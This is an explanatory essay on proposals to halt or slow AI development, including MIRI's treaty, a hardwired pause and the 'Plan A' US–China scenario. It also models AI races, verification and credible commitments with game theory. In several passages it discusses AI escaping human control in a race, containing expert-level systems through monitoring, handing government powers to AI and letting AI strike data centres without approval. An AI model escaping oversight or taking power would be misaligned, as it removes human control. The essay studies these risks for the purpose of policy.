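Algorithms improve even if the number of chips stays the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this seriously limits how long a halt could last. Governments find it much harder to monitor ideas than to count chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that any computing power that escapes the controls can do more as algorithms improve.

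Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall 59,000-fold over ten years. The table shows how many chips someone would need to repeat a training run that takes 100,000 chips today, in the same number of months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
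| 1.2-fold | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2-fold | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 410 | 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. At the historical rate of progress, a ten-year halt that relied on finding secret data centres would therefore fail after roughly two to four years. To last ten years, it would have to limit yearly progress to about 1.3-fold, or 1.6-fold if inspectors learned to find groups of 1,000 chips.

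This is why the treaty bans research, though Scher and colleagues say that doing so is normally a bad idea. Without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues don't think the public should accept and aren't sure would work. A halt would slow algorithmic research even without the ban, since scientists couldn't test their ideas in large training runs. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement at once, and a similar discovery during a halt might come without warning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that cheaters could do forbidden research on a small hidden cluster and then use the results in a larger, monitored one.

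The hardwired pause could face the same problem. According to the proposal, it could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved quickly, the pause would end when governments could no longer enforce it, even if no one had learned to build AI safely.

### Getting out again

Critics also fear the opposite failure, in which the halt holds but never ends. Regulators could face blame for an accident but not for a cure that nobody discovered. Companies that sold approved models would profit from having no new competitors. In 1974, biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments, then resumed them within a few years under new safety rules. But they were a small community with a fairly clear idea of the risks, and no treaty between rival powers prevented them from resuming.

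Some advocates of a halt would leave the decision about whether to resume development for later. *What happens after we stop AI* compares stopping to turning off a stove burner, after which people can decide whether to light it again. It argues that everyone should have a say in that decision and that the public needs time to learn about AI first. Leaving the decision open may help build a coalition, since people who disagree about AI's place in society can still agree to stop. However, it gives no assurance to people who worry about stagnation, and they may therefore oppose the halt.

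Carlsmith calls stopping progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". Green-lighting is harder to design because an international body judging whether a new model was safe would probably need to see how it worked, and companies and countries would be reluctant to share their best algorithms. Governments may need a workable approval process within a few years if better algorithms gradually undermine the halt. Alignment research has to continue in the meantime, and Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to abandon it and campaign for a halt instead.

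Ending a halt may also be dangerous. Carlsmith shares Bostrom's worry that an "overhang" of unused hardware or ideas could cause sudden progress afterwards. MIRI's treaty allows factories to keep making chips that can train AI, so a country could start training on a large stock of them as soon as the treaty lapsed. The draft treaty lets the Council cap chip production for this reason. The hardwired pause reduces this risk, because few training chips would be left after ten years and companies would have to rebuild their capacity.

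### Power over the halt

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a body with the power to inspect every data centre, forbid research and disable chips. They argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They also think a halt would give societies time to prepare better institutions.

This is a fair comparison if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and obey its makers. But the treaty would only postpone the problem, because a single global project would follow the halt, and whoever ran it would have the kind of power Scher and colleagues fear. The *Mint* piece raises a smaller version of the same worry, that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them.

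Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously than Scher and colleagues do. An international halt, unlike a company slowing down by itself, needs a powerful enforcer, especially if the enforcer must also approve new development. Carlsmith also fears that a badly designed halt could give authoritarian states an advantage. On balance, though, Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI, and thinks that even a limited or temporary slowdown could do a lot of good. But at some point the available ways of slowing AI may do more harm than the remaining risk of misalignment.

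### Whether rivals would hold back

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by racing whatever the other did. In one example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both hold back.

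Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 50, a shared future at 75 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 on average and holding back is worth 67.5, so the country should hold back too. If the rival rushes, winning the race is still worth 50, but letting the rival win is worth only 20. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase hares alone if they don't trust one another.

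With these risks, if a rival holds back, a country does better to hold back too, as long as it values a future led by the rival at more than about a ninth of one it leads itself. But this result depends on how much safety the halt achieves. If holding back cut the risk only to 40%, it would be worth 45, and rushing would again be the better choice. The result depends just as much on how dangerous each government believes rushing to be. A government that put the risk at 5% would expect 95 from winning the race, more than any shared future could be worth to it. Inspections can show each country what the other is doing, but they won't change the mind of a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

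Fithian and Holliday assume the United States and China both want to stop if each can verify that the other has stopped. Neither government wants this now. Holliday thinks severe cyberattacks could change their minds quickly, and Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the treaty in stages. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more modest first step, in which companies disclose how they use their computing power and shift much of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI makes progress extremely fast, by about a year. They would use that year to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

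Waiting for a crisis could make a halt impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and how easily governments could regain it. It rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, and a loss of control over new chip production as difficult to reverse. It rates the damage as almost impossible to undo if someone releases AI models that can operate and spread by themselves, or finds a way to build powerful AI with far less computation.

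## Plan A: a US–China agreement to reach superintelligence around 2040

MIRI's treaty and the hardwired pause leave open when development should resume, but *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sets a date. The project is run by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or rule by a tiny group. In the new scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

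Plan A is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that American leaders make only good decisions in the story, while everyone else behaves realistically and China tries to outwit America whenever it would benefit. The scenario can therefore test whether a good American policy would work against an uncooperative rival, but it can't show that America would adopt the policy.

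### The steps to 2040

AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the scenario, and the new president offers China a deal.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries agree, declare their AI chips and stop new training runs for a time |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development stops at the level of the best human experts |
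| Until about 2040 | AI systems at that level work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Aligned AI takes over a few critical powers of government, and superintelligence follows |

Under the deal, both governments first require the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They also send inspectors to the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and governments should be able to trace most of the rest through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips in total. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

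Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train and sell models, but only in these data centres and only up to the ceiling. The two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They also try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread.

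Development stops at expert level because methods that more or less work on today's models might still work on systems that aren't much more capable. If those methods fail, guarded data centres and constant monitoring are supposed to contain the systems. The authors don't think a superintelligence could be contained this way. Huge numbers of expert-level systems then do alignment research. They might eventually replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove behaves well.

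Alexander writes that this research would last about ten years, but a stop in the mid-2030s and a handover in 2040 would leave only about five. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could plausibly do it in a few years. At that speed, each AI would do 500 years of thinking in five years, but the humans checking the results would still think at normal speed.

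At the handover, AI gets what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer". A president would still run the country from day to day, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them during a coup. The plan calls for this because most of the dangers of waiting come from people, who might break the deal or start a war. After the handover there is much less reason to hurry. Superintelligence follows quickly in the story, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

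### Open research and shared wealth

Under Plan A, companies publish how they design, train and align their models. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Customers' conversations also stay private. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous methods and for hidden biases that companies had trained into their models. Competitors could also catch up, so no single firm or government would control the only expert-level AI. The weights stay secret because a hidden project could use them to speed up its own research, and because anyone who has them can easily remove the model's safeguards.

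The scenario's economy grows extremely fast even though AI development has slowed. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Other countries that follow the rules can use the AI systems, host data centres and receive a share of the wealth.

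Such growth could start another race. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore cap growth at about one doubling a year and confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all of them can inspect.

Many readers find these growth figures hard to believe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that they are optimistic but thinks slower growth wouldn't change the main recommendations. This seems right for the inspections and the ceiling, but smaller benefits would give voters and other governments less reason to keep the deal.

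### A speed limit with a deadline

Plan A calls for AI to advance as fast as safety allows, mainly because agreements tend to break down over time. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, but Russia and the United States stopped cooperating on them in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the scenario's supplements estimates a 48% chance that Plan A's deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6.5% a year, which would give the deal a 27% chance of lasting 20 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50.

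Hidden chips are another reason. If inspectors find 98.5% of existing chips, a government could be using the other 1.5% to develop military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Building more chips in the open would also shrink the hidden project's share of the world's computing power. If total computing power grew a hundredfold and the hidden stock stayed the same, that share would fall from 1.5% to 0.015%.

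Better hardware and algorithms would also weaken the inspections over time, as they would in a long halt. Alexander also cites the background risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics as a reason to limit the delay. He thinks this risk alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the other reasons would, but still decades rather than centuries.

A small change to Binder's rule for humanity as a whole shows how a fragile agreement creates a deadline. Suppose the deal has a yearly chance h of collapsing, and a collapse restarts a race that ends in catastrophe with probability q. Safety research lowers the launch risk p at a rate of k a year. Waiting a short time, d years, loses h(q − p)d, because the world may have to race instead of launching carefully, and gains kpd. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

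p* = hq/(h + k).

The table gives the best wait if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Race carries a 50% risk | Race carries an 80% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 years | 19 years |
| 2% | 18 years | 13 years |
| 6.5% | 9 years | 5 years |
| 15% | 5 years | 5 months |

With the supplement's 6.5% and a 50% race, the best wait is about nine years, close to the decade that Plan A adds. Binder's own rule gave 39 years for the same research because the only risk it included during the wait was a background risk of 0.1% a year. Two people who agree about alignment may therefore disagree about whether to choose Plan A or a 30-year halt because one trusts treaties more.

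The launch risk after nine years would still be about 20%. The deadline is political, and the science may not be ready by then. Plan A allows the stop at expert level to continue if alignment remains unsolved, but each extra year carries the same danger that the deal will collapse.

### Why each side might sign and comply

Plan A predicts that China would sign because it is behind. An enforced tie would be better for Beijing than losing, and Chinese leaders have reason to fear social disruption and AI that nobody controls. The American president in the scenario signs because slowing down alone would let China catch up, while carrying on would leave the government with little control over events. Kokotajlo thinks the leading country has more reason to hold back than it had with nuclear weapons, because a country's own missiles are very unlikely to attack it or make its president a dictator,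 whereas AI might do either.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to make cheating pointless. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, though each could keep chips equivalent to its earlier stock in storage.

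Alexander describes the deal as "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. It would also have to trust its rival not to use inspections for spying.

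Money is a minor obstacle. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time is a bigger problem. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one to two years to prepare, but Friedman points out that the project's assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, a few weeks before the scenario's new president would take office. Plan A's authors accept that late equipment would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but still think it would be the best available course.

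The people who wrote Plan A don't think it is likely to happen. Individual authors put the chance at 3–15%, according to Friedman. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with him. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the figure was 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

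The 15% figure is hard to reconcile with the supplement's estimate of collapse. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not escape human control in a race. If 48% of deals ended in such a race, collapses alone would produce a risk of about 24%. The estimates can be consistent, because some impaired deals might survive and destroying the new chips might make the next race safer. But 15% is plausible only if many failures of the deal are fairly mild.

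### The bargaining problem

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't settle how rivals should divide power. Plan A attracts China by giving it America's algorithms and time to catch up, but those concessions would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. Mowshowitz collects similar doubts from others, who expect America to insist on staying ahead and China to refuse to stay behind.

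The values from Carlsmith's example can show when a bargain is possible. Each country values a future it leads at 100, a shared one at 75, one its rival leads at 50, and extinction at 0. Suppose America has an 80% chance of winning a race. Racing is then worth 90 to America and 60 to China, each multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. An equal deal with a 15% risk of catastrophe is worth about 64 to each country.

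China should accept this deal even if it thinks racing carries no risk. America should accept only if it puts the risk of racing above 29%. But if Chinese leaders think they have an even chance of winning, they should accept only if they put the risk above 15%. Inspections don't change these thresholds, because they make it easier to check whether a government is keeping its promise without making the deal's outcome more attractive to it.

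China may also be more confident than Plan A assumes. It already leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and might not see being several months behind in AI as a threat to its future. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own, because the Communist Party treats technological independence as essential to its survival. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, repeats the view that the present course is terrible for China and that Beijing will realise this as American models improve. The plan depends on Chinese leaders reaching that conclusion before the race is over.

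Even after signing, the two governments might disagree about whether a training method was safe. The scenario leaves such disputes to a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power. The authors considered proposing firmer rules but decided that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. But a government might hesitate to make its data centres easy to destroy before it knew how the countries would settle routine disputes.

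Friedman prefers to begin with smaller obligations, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and shared tests for catastrophic abilities. The agreement would include withdrawal periods and outside arbitrators. Plan A would be a distant possible endpoint. His approach is easier to start, but it may take too long. If AI research becomes fully automated around 2028, hotlines and shared tests won't slow it down.

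### Wise leaders by assumption

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, calls its method "selective optimism". Readers can't easily tell which events the authors consider realistic and which they merely hope for. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. In their answer to Krier, the authors admit that the format blurs this distinction, but they think most policy papers do worse by avoiding definite claims about the future.

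The wise president would have to share power with others. Friedman notes that private companies own America's laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. He thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly directing industry as China does and China opening itself to auditors as America might. Part of Alexander's answer to the shortage of political will is AI forecasters trustworthy enough that they could convince voters and politicians that particular policies would work, but the president has to negotiate the deal before those forecasters exist.

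A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined regulation under less heroic officials. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that its model has become more capable, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that a floating data centre will harm fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, researchers find faint signs that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war on the basis of a test score. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

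Plan A's best reply is that politics can change quickly. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who pointed out that in January 2020 almost nobody would have predicted the Trump administration's huge unemployment payments during the pandemic. A crisis can make an unlikely policy possible, and governments often choose from plans that already exist. This is a good reason to write Plan A, but a crisis could equally lead to a hurried race or a badly designed ban.

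Krier worries more about leaders who are competent and malicious. The deal would give governments taps on the networks of AI data centres and the power to shut down most training. Plan A argues that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, and that publishing what the taps reveal about research would spread power among the public and other countries. Secrecy inside a few companies is also dangerous. But commandeering a company is a visible emergency measure, whereas permanent monitoring equipment would make quiet abuse much easier, especially once most of the economy ran on AI. Plan A includes limits on storing customers' conversations, but neither country has a strong way to make the other respect the privacy of its own citizens.

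### Algorithms that escape the plan

Another commenter feared that researchers would discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Inspecting data centres would then be of little use, and Plan A's openness would give everyone, including hidden projects, access to the discovery. The commenter wanted legal penalties for sharing such research, since much of the progress in AI has come from scientists publishing their ideas.

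One author replied that restricting scientific speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to stronger measures if there was enough political support. Secrecy might also fail to keep the deal stable, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

The authors expect openness to help slow research, because a company that must publish a discovery earns less from it. They also want regulators to steer companies towards larger training runs and ban dangerous methods. Romeo Dean, another author, said on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Defenders of the plan add that most improvements in algorithms help only people with a great deal of computing power. If so, a small laboratory is unlikely to overturn the deal, but if they are wrong, it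 could fail suddenly even if both governments were honest.

### Too many chips

Tom Davidson makes a more technical criticism in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing, which Davidson compares to dry wood piling up near a fire. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By Plan A's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040, it could take less than a day. Whoever broke the deal could also immediately use all the published algorithms that regulators had banned.

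How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If racing would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race can hardly be worse. But if the risk is only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could create a danger that didn't exist before.

Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to solve this problem, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. They might need days to confirm a violation, and by then it could be too late. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, and would lose its own in return. At that stage of AI development, this would mean destroying most of both economies.

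Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from destroying a cheater's data centres. China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so would cut its computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. In 2040, America has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, but if only the stored chips survived, America would have 80% and China 8%.

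Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable but would give AI control of a devastating weapon before the 2040 handover, when the authors expect to know that AI is safe enough for such a role. Friedman fears that exposed data centres would also tempt each side to strike first during a false alarm.

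Davidson leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A at first, by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. Limiting chips could also buy time for alignment by making a race after a collapse less dangerous. In the table of best waits, a more dangerous race cuts the wait from nine years to five. However, large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow, and better algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

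Someone who worked on the scenario at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, also favours tight limits on chips and thinks they might provide 15 to 30 more years in many cases. Another commenter would go further and destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that if the deal broke down, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of chips, could gain a decisive lead in a world without them.

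Davidson also worries that China could win if the deal collapsed, because Plan A would leave it with far more computing power and all of America's algorithms. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still believes the plan would reduce the danger from AI itself by much more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship.

### People who want more time, and people who see no danger

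Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and people to continue even if the honest answer was to stop. He hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to a longer halt, which the proposal calls Plan S and treats as a serious alternative. A deadline makes that switch harder, because the same leaders would be worried that the deal was about to collapse.

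Another critic, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, doesn't accept that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and finds the whole scenario implausible. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks most of the argument over Plan A comes from this disagreement about what AI will be able to do. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the plan would impose heavy controls for little benefit. If superintelligence is likely by 2030, he considers Plan A naive, but less so than any alternative.

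Buterin doesn't know which is true, and he proposes that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify slowing down, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics don't expect these events and people who fear AI do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect them to honour it, when AI developers have already rushed past many events that people once called red lines.

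## Why a promise to slow down is hard to believe

Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect AI developers to honour Buterin's proposal, and the same question applies to every plan for slowing down. Developers might break their word because one that slows down may lose to a rival that doesn't. Even a developer without rivals might do so, because keeping a promise that is worth making today may later mean giving up a lot.

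### Two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 2 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed down, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to slow down is worthless here, because each developer would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would not.

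*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between countries by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the measure leaves out the risk of misalignment, which would hurt the winner too.

Now suppose that this shared risk makes racing alone worth 3 and slowing together worth 4.

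| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's example. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better only if p is above two-thirds. If two developers each think the other has a 60% chance of slowing, both will race, although both would rather slow down together.

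Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on the prize and the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives an exact condition. In its model, the first of two countries to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, but if either speeds up, both lose c. Equally fast countries have equal chances of winning, and a cautious country has a probability x of beating one that speeds up. A country that speeds up against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, the gain is 18, so mutual caution is stable when c is above 18.

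Some people doubt that the danger is great enough to justify holding back. Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI is the same act as using it. A country that held back therefore could not retaliate against one that built AGI in secret. Ash concludes that holding back makes sense only for people who put the chance of doom well above 50%. According to the post, however, that threshold depends on how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause can be stable once the risk exceeds 10%.

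A pause can be stable and still require a lot of trust. The post's model assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that both sides are equally likely to win. If the risk is q, the model's payoffs imply that slowing is best only when the rival's chance of slowing is above (1 − q)/(9q).

| Risk that the winner loses control | Confidence in the rival needed to slow down |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
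| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

Ash's worry about secret projects is therefore most serious when the risk is moderate. At 11% or 12%, even a small doubt that the rival is keeping its promise would restart the race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how bad the catastrophe would be. By their formulas, two equally advanced countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If one country has a clear lead, it may pause out of fear while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. In this model, the country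 that is behind is therefore more tempted to cheat on a deal, though Plan A expects it to welcome one.

### What verification changes

Inspections can make a developer more confident that its rival will slow down. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and inspectors catch half of all secret races without raising false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a clean report raises that chance to 67%, just enough to make slowing worthwhile in the stag hunt above. If the developer starts at 20%, inspectors have to catch seven out of eight secret races for a clean report to reach the same 67%.

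Inspections also reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race early nine times out of ten, and the honest developer responds by racing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival who slows now yields an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, or 2.2, which is less than the 3 from slowing together. Slowing against a rival who races yields 1.8 instead of 0. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt, in which slowing is best if the rival is at least 20% likely to slow. In the original stag hunt, the same inspections lower that threshold from 67% to about 10%.

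The inspectors would have to notice a violation while there was still time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres would make training runs extremely hard to hide.

Fear of retaliation may still fade as AGI approaches. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating in the next round, but in Abraham and colleagues' model the game ends when somebody builds AGI. If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, there is no later round, and the condition for cooperation is the same as in the one-off game. An agreement could therefore work for years and then fail when AGI is close, which is when it matters most.

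### When knowing more makes a race worse

Information about rivals can also increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so choosing less safety improves a team's chances. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster.

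When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness. Teams also have a level of enmity. At 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give in five cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
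|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity and a larger µ always make the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. The race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it would probably lose otherwise. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team takes risks with safety whenever the runner-up is close. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more is completely careful. Public information is safer than private information only when enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row.

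In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, developers who don't know how close a rival is hurry to deploy first, and reliable monitoring helps if it shows that the rival is far from ready. Both models predict that a leader who knows it is far ahead will be careful. If the race is close, it may therefore be best for inspectors to report whether each side is keeping its promise but not how far it has got. This would be difficult because the records that prove compliance also reveal a good deal about progress.

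### Promises that become expensive

Even a developer with no rivals might break a promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government's best plan may no longer be its best choice once people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates it with flood relief. A government might try to discourage building on a flood plain by announcing that it will never pay for flood damage. But once families live there and the river floods, refusing to help them looks cruel and pointless. People expect the government to give in, so they build anyway.

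A company's promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose lawmakers will leave a company unregulated if they believe it will pause when its AI becomes dangerous. Avoiding regulation is worth 20 to the company, and the pause will cost it 15, so the promise is worth making. But when the time comes to pause, the company has already gained the 20, and breaking the promise saves it 15. Lawmakers who foresee this will regulate the company now. It then misses the net gain of 5 that a believable promise would have brought, even if its leaders are sincere.

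A penalty of more than 15 for breaking the promise would solve the problem. The company would keep its word, so it would never pay the penalty and would end up 5 better off. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the theory of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls realising as a graduate student that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight.

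Time inconsistency can also undermine a promise to resume development after a long halt. Governments might make the promise sincerely to win support for the halt, but have little reason to keep it once the halt is in place.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways AI makes the problem harder. The paper is about an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the same difficulties affect a promise to slow down. First, a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country or company on the verge of enormous power. If breaking the promise in the example were worth 1,000 instead of 15, a penalty of 20 would make no difference. Second, leaders and their aims change, so their sincerity now is weak evidence of how they or their successors will act once they have that power.

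### What makes a promise credible

Penalties, reputation, sunk costs, outside verification and losing the ability to break the promise can all make a promise to slow down easier to believe. Several of these are "costly signals", and *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives examples of such signals in AI.

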